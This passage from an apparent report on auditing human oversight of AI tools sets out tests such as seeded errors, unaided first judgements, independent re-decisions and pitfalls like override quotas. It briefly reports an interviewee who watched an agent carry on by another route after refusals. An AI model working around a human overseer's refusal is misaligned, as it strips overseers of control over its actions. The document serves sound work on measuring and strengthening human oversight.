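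2. **After launch, keep a random share of cases without the tool.** The simplest way is to hide its output on, say, one case in ten. But people carry habits from one case to the next. In the Dane County trial, as Raji and Liu explain, a single judge saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases and might have used it differently if it had always been there. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising case by case gives biased estimates when people become complacent, tire of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on the tool. An organisation with enough reviewers should instead randomly assign some of them to work without it for a few months. It should keep storing the hidden output, so that it can see whether the other reviewers' decisions have moved towards the tool.

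3. **Log first judgements on a random sample.** The reviewer records an answer, sees the tool's answer and then makes a final decision. Recording an answer may make people read more carefully, so the organisation should also compare final decisions in this sample with those in ordinary cases.

4. **Seed errors.** The best choices are mistakes that the tool has really made and that a careful reviewer could detect from the screen. Hunter and colleagues show that a language model can produce convincing wrong answers when told to, though someone should check that each answer is wrong in the intended way. Other reviewers should see the same cases with the correct output or with none. The organisation must intercept any harmful decision before it takes effect. Where that is too risky, as in Hunter and colleagues' example of nuclear command and control, the test belongs in a training exercise.

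5. **Have someone independently re-decide some overrides and some acceptances.** This person shouldn't see the tool's answer or the reviewer's. Checking only the overrides would miss every error that reviewers accepted.

The fifth step estimates what share of real errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 outputs, accepting 9,700 and overriding 300. The second decider checks all 300 overrides and finds that 60 corrected a mistake and 240 replaced a right answer. She also checks 500 randomly chosen acceptances and finds 10 errors, or 2%, which implies about 194 errors among all 9,700. The reviewers therefore caught about 60 of 254 errors, or 24%. Because the sample contained only 10 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 39%.

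In this example, the reviewers corrected 60 outputs and spoiled 240, so they made the decisions less accurate. That would be a strong argument against reviewing benefit claims, but perhaps not against reviewing an agent's commands, where refusing a harmless command may waste a minute and approving a dangerous one may destroy a week's work. If a missed danger does a hundred times as much harm as a needless refusal, catching 60 dangerous commands outweighs refusing 240 harmless ones. The organisation should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it sees the results.

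An overseer's refusal also has to stop the agent from doing what was refused. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and was unsure whether it was still respecting the limit. The re-decision step should therefore include what the agent did after a refusal.

### What the results indicate

No single result settles whether reviewers have abdicated, but combinations of results narrow the possibilities.

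| What the tests find | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree more than before, catch most seeded errors and rarely reject correct outputs | A consistency gain, with a working human check | Repeat the test after a few months |
| Reviewers agree more but miss seeded errors that people without the tool's output avoid | Abdication or strong automation bias, or pressure not to override | Look at first judgements and at what an override costs the reviewer |
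| Reviewers miss seeded errors, and so do people without the tool's output | The errors are too hard, or the screen hides the evidence | Improve the display and test again |
| Decisions are more accurate than before, but reviewers catch few seeded errors | A good tool with little human check | Add another safeguard, or openly automate routine cases |
| First judgements are right, but final decisions follow wrong outputs | Reviewers read the file, then defer | Try showing the output later |
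| Reviewers catch seeded errors but miss many real ones | They recognise the tests, or the real errors are harder | Seed mistakes that the tool has really made |
| Reviewers catch errors early in a session but not late | Fatigue or habituation | Shorten sessions or cut the number of requests |
| Reviewers override right and wrong outputs equally often | Overrides are adding noise | Look for general distrust of the tool or an override quota |
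| Approvals rise and comments fall, but nobody has measured quality | Better outputs, less scrutiny or both | Seed equally difficult errors at regular intervals |

### Costs and failure modes

Testing takes time. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes for a case with the tool and ten without it. Asking for an unaided first judgement in a tenth of cases would raise the average time per case from 4 minutes to about 4.6, a 15% increase. Independently re-deciding 800 cases at ten minutes each would take about 133 hours. If the tool improves decisions, people whose cases go to reviewers without it will also get worse decisions on average. A small organisation might run only the seeded-error test and the re-decisions, which most directly show whether reviewers catch mistakes.

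Reviewers may learn to spot the tests if, for example, seeded errors all involve an implausibly large payment or arrive on Monday mornings, and colleagues will warn one another. The catch rate will then rise even if nobody reads ordinary files more carefully. It helps to vary the errors and their timing, and to compare the catch rate on seeded errors with the estimate from re-decisions.

Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills can make staff anxious about being tricked, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each drill's purpose afterwards and starting with mild responses, such as a warning, before sending anyone on a course. Telling staff in advance that drills will happen, but not when, would probably reduce resentment.

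Override quotas, which are meant to stop reviewers from accepting everything, encourage arbitrary overrides. Suppose a manager requires reviewers to override 5% of outputs. A reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and correctly overrides 10. She needs 40 more overrides to meet her quota, so she picks them at random. Nearly all of those outputs were right, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 50, while the 5% override rate on the manager's dashboard looks healthy.

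A limit on overrides can do similar damage. If the same reviewer found all 20 errors but could override only 1% of outputs, she would have to let 10 of them through. Rewarding people only for catching seeded errors is also flawed, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Any target should count correct outputs rejected as well as wrong ones accepted.

If reviewers do poorly on a test, adding explanations, warnings or training may not help. In the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, such measures improved people's ability to rely on AI appropriately in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. An organisation should therefore try a change on a random group of reviewers and test them again before making the change for everyone.

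An organisation may do better to make its reviewers' job easier. When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify giving agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or actions that users can undo. If software blocks the plainly dangerous commands and can reverse most of the others, reviewers will have fewer requests to read and more time for each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with its automatic checker running. Tests of those reviewers need to include errors seeded in high-stakes changes, because a catch rate measured on routine requests may not apply to them.
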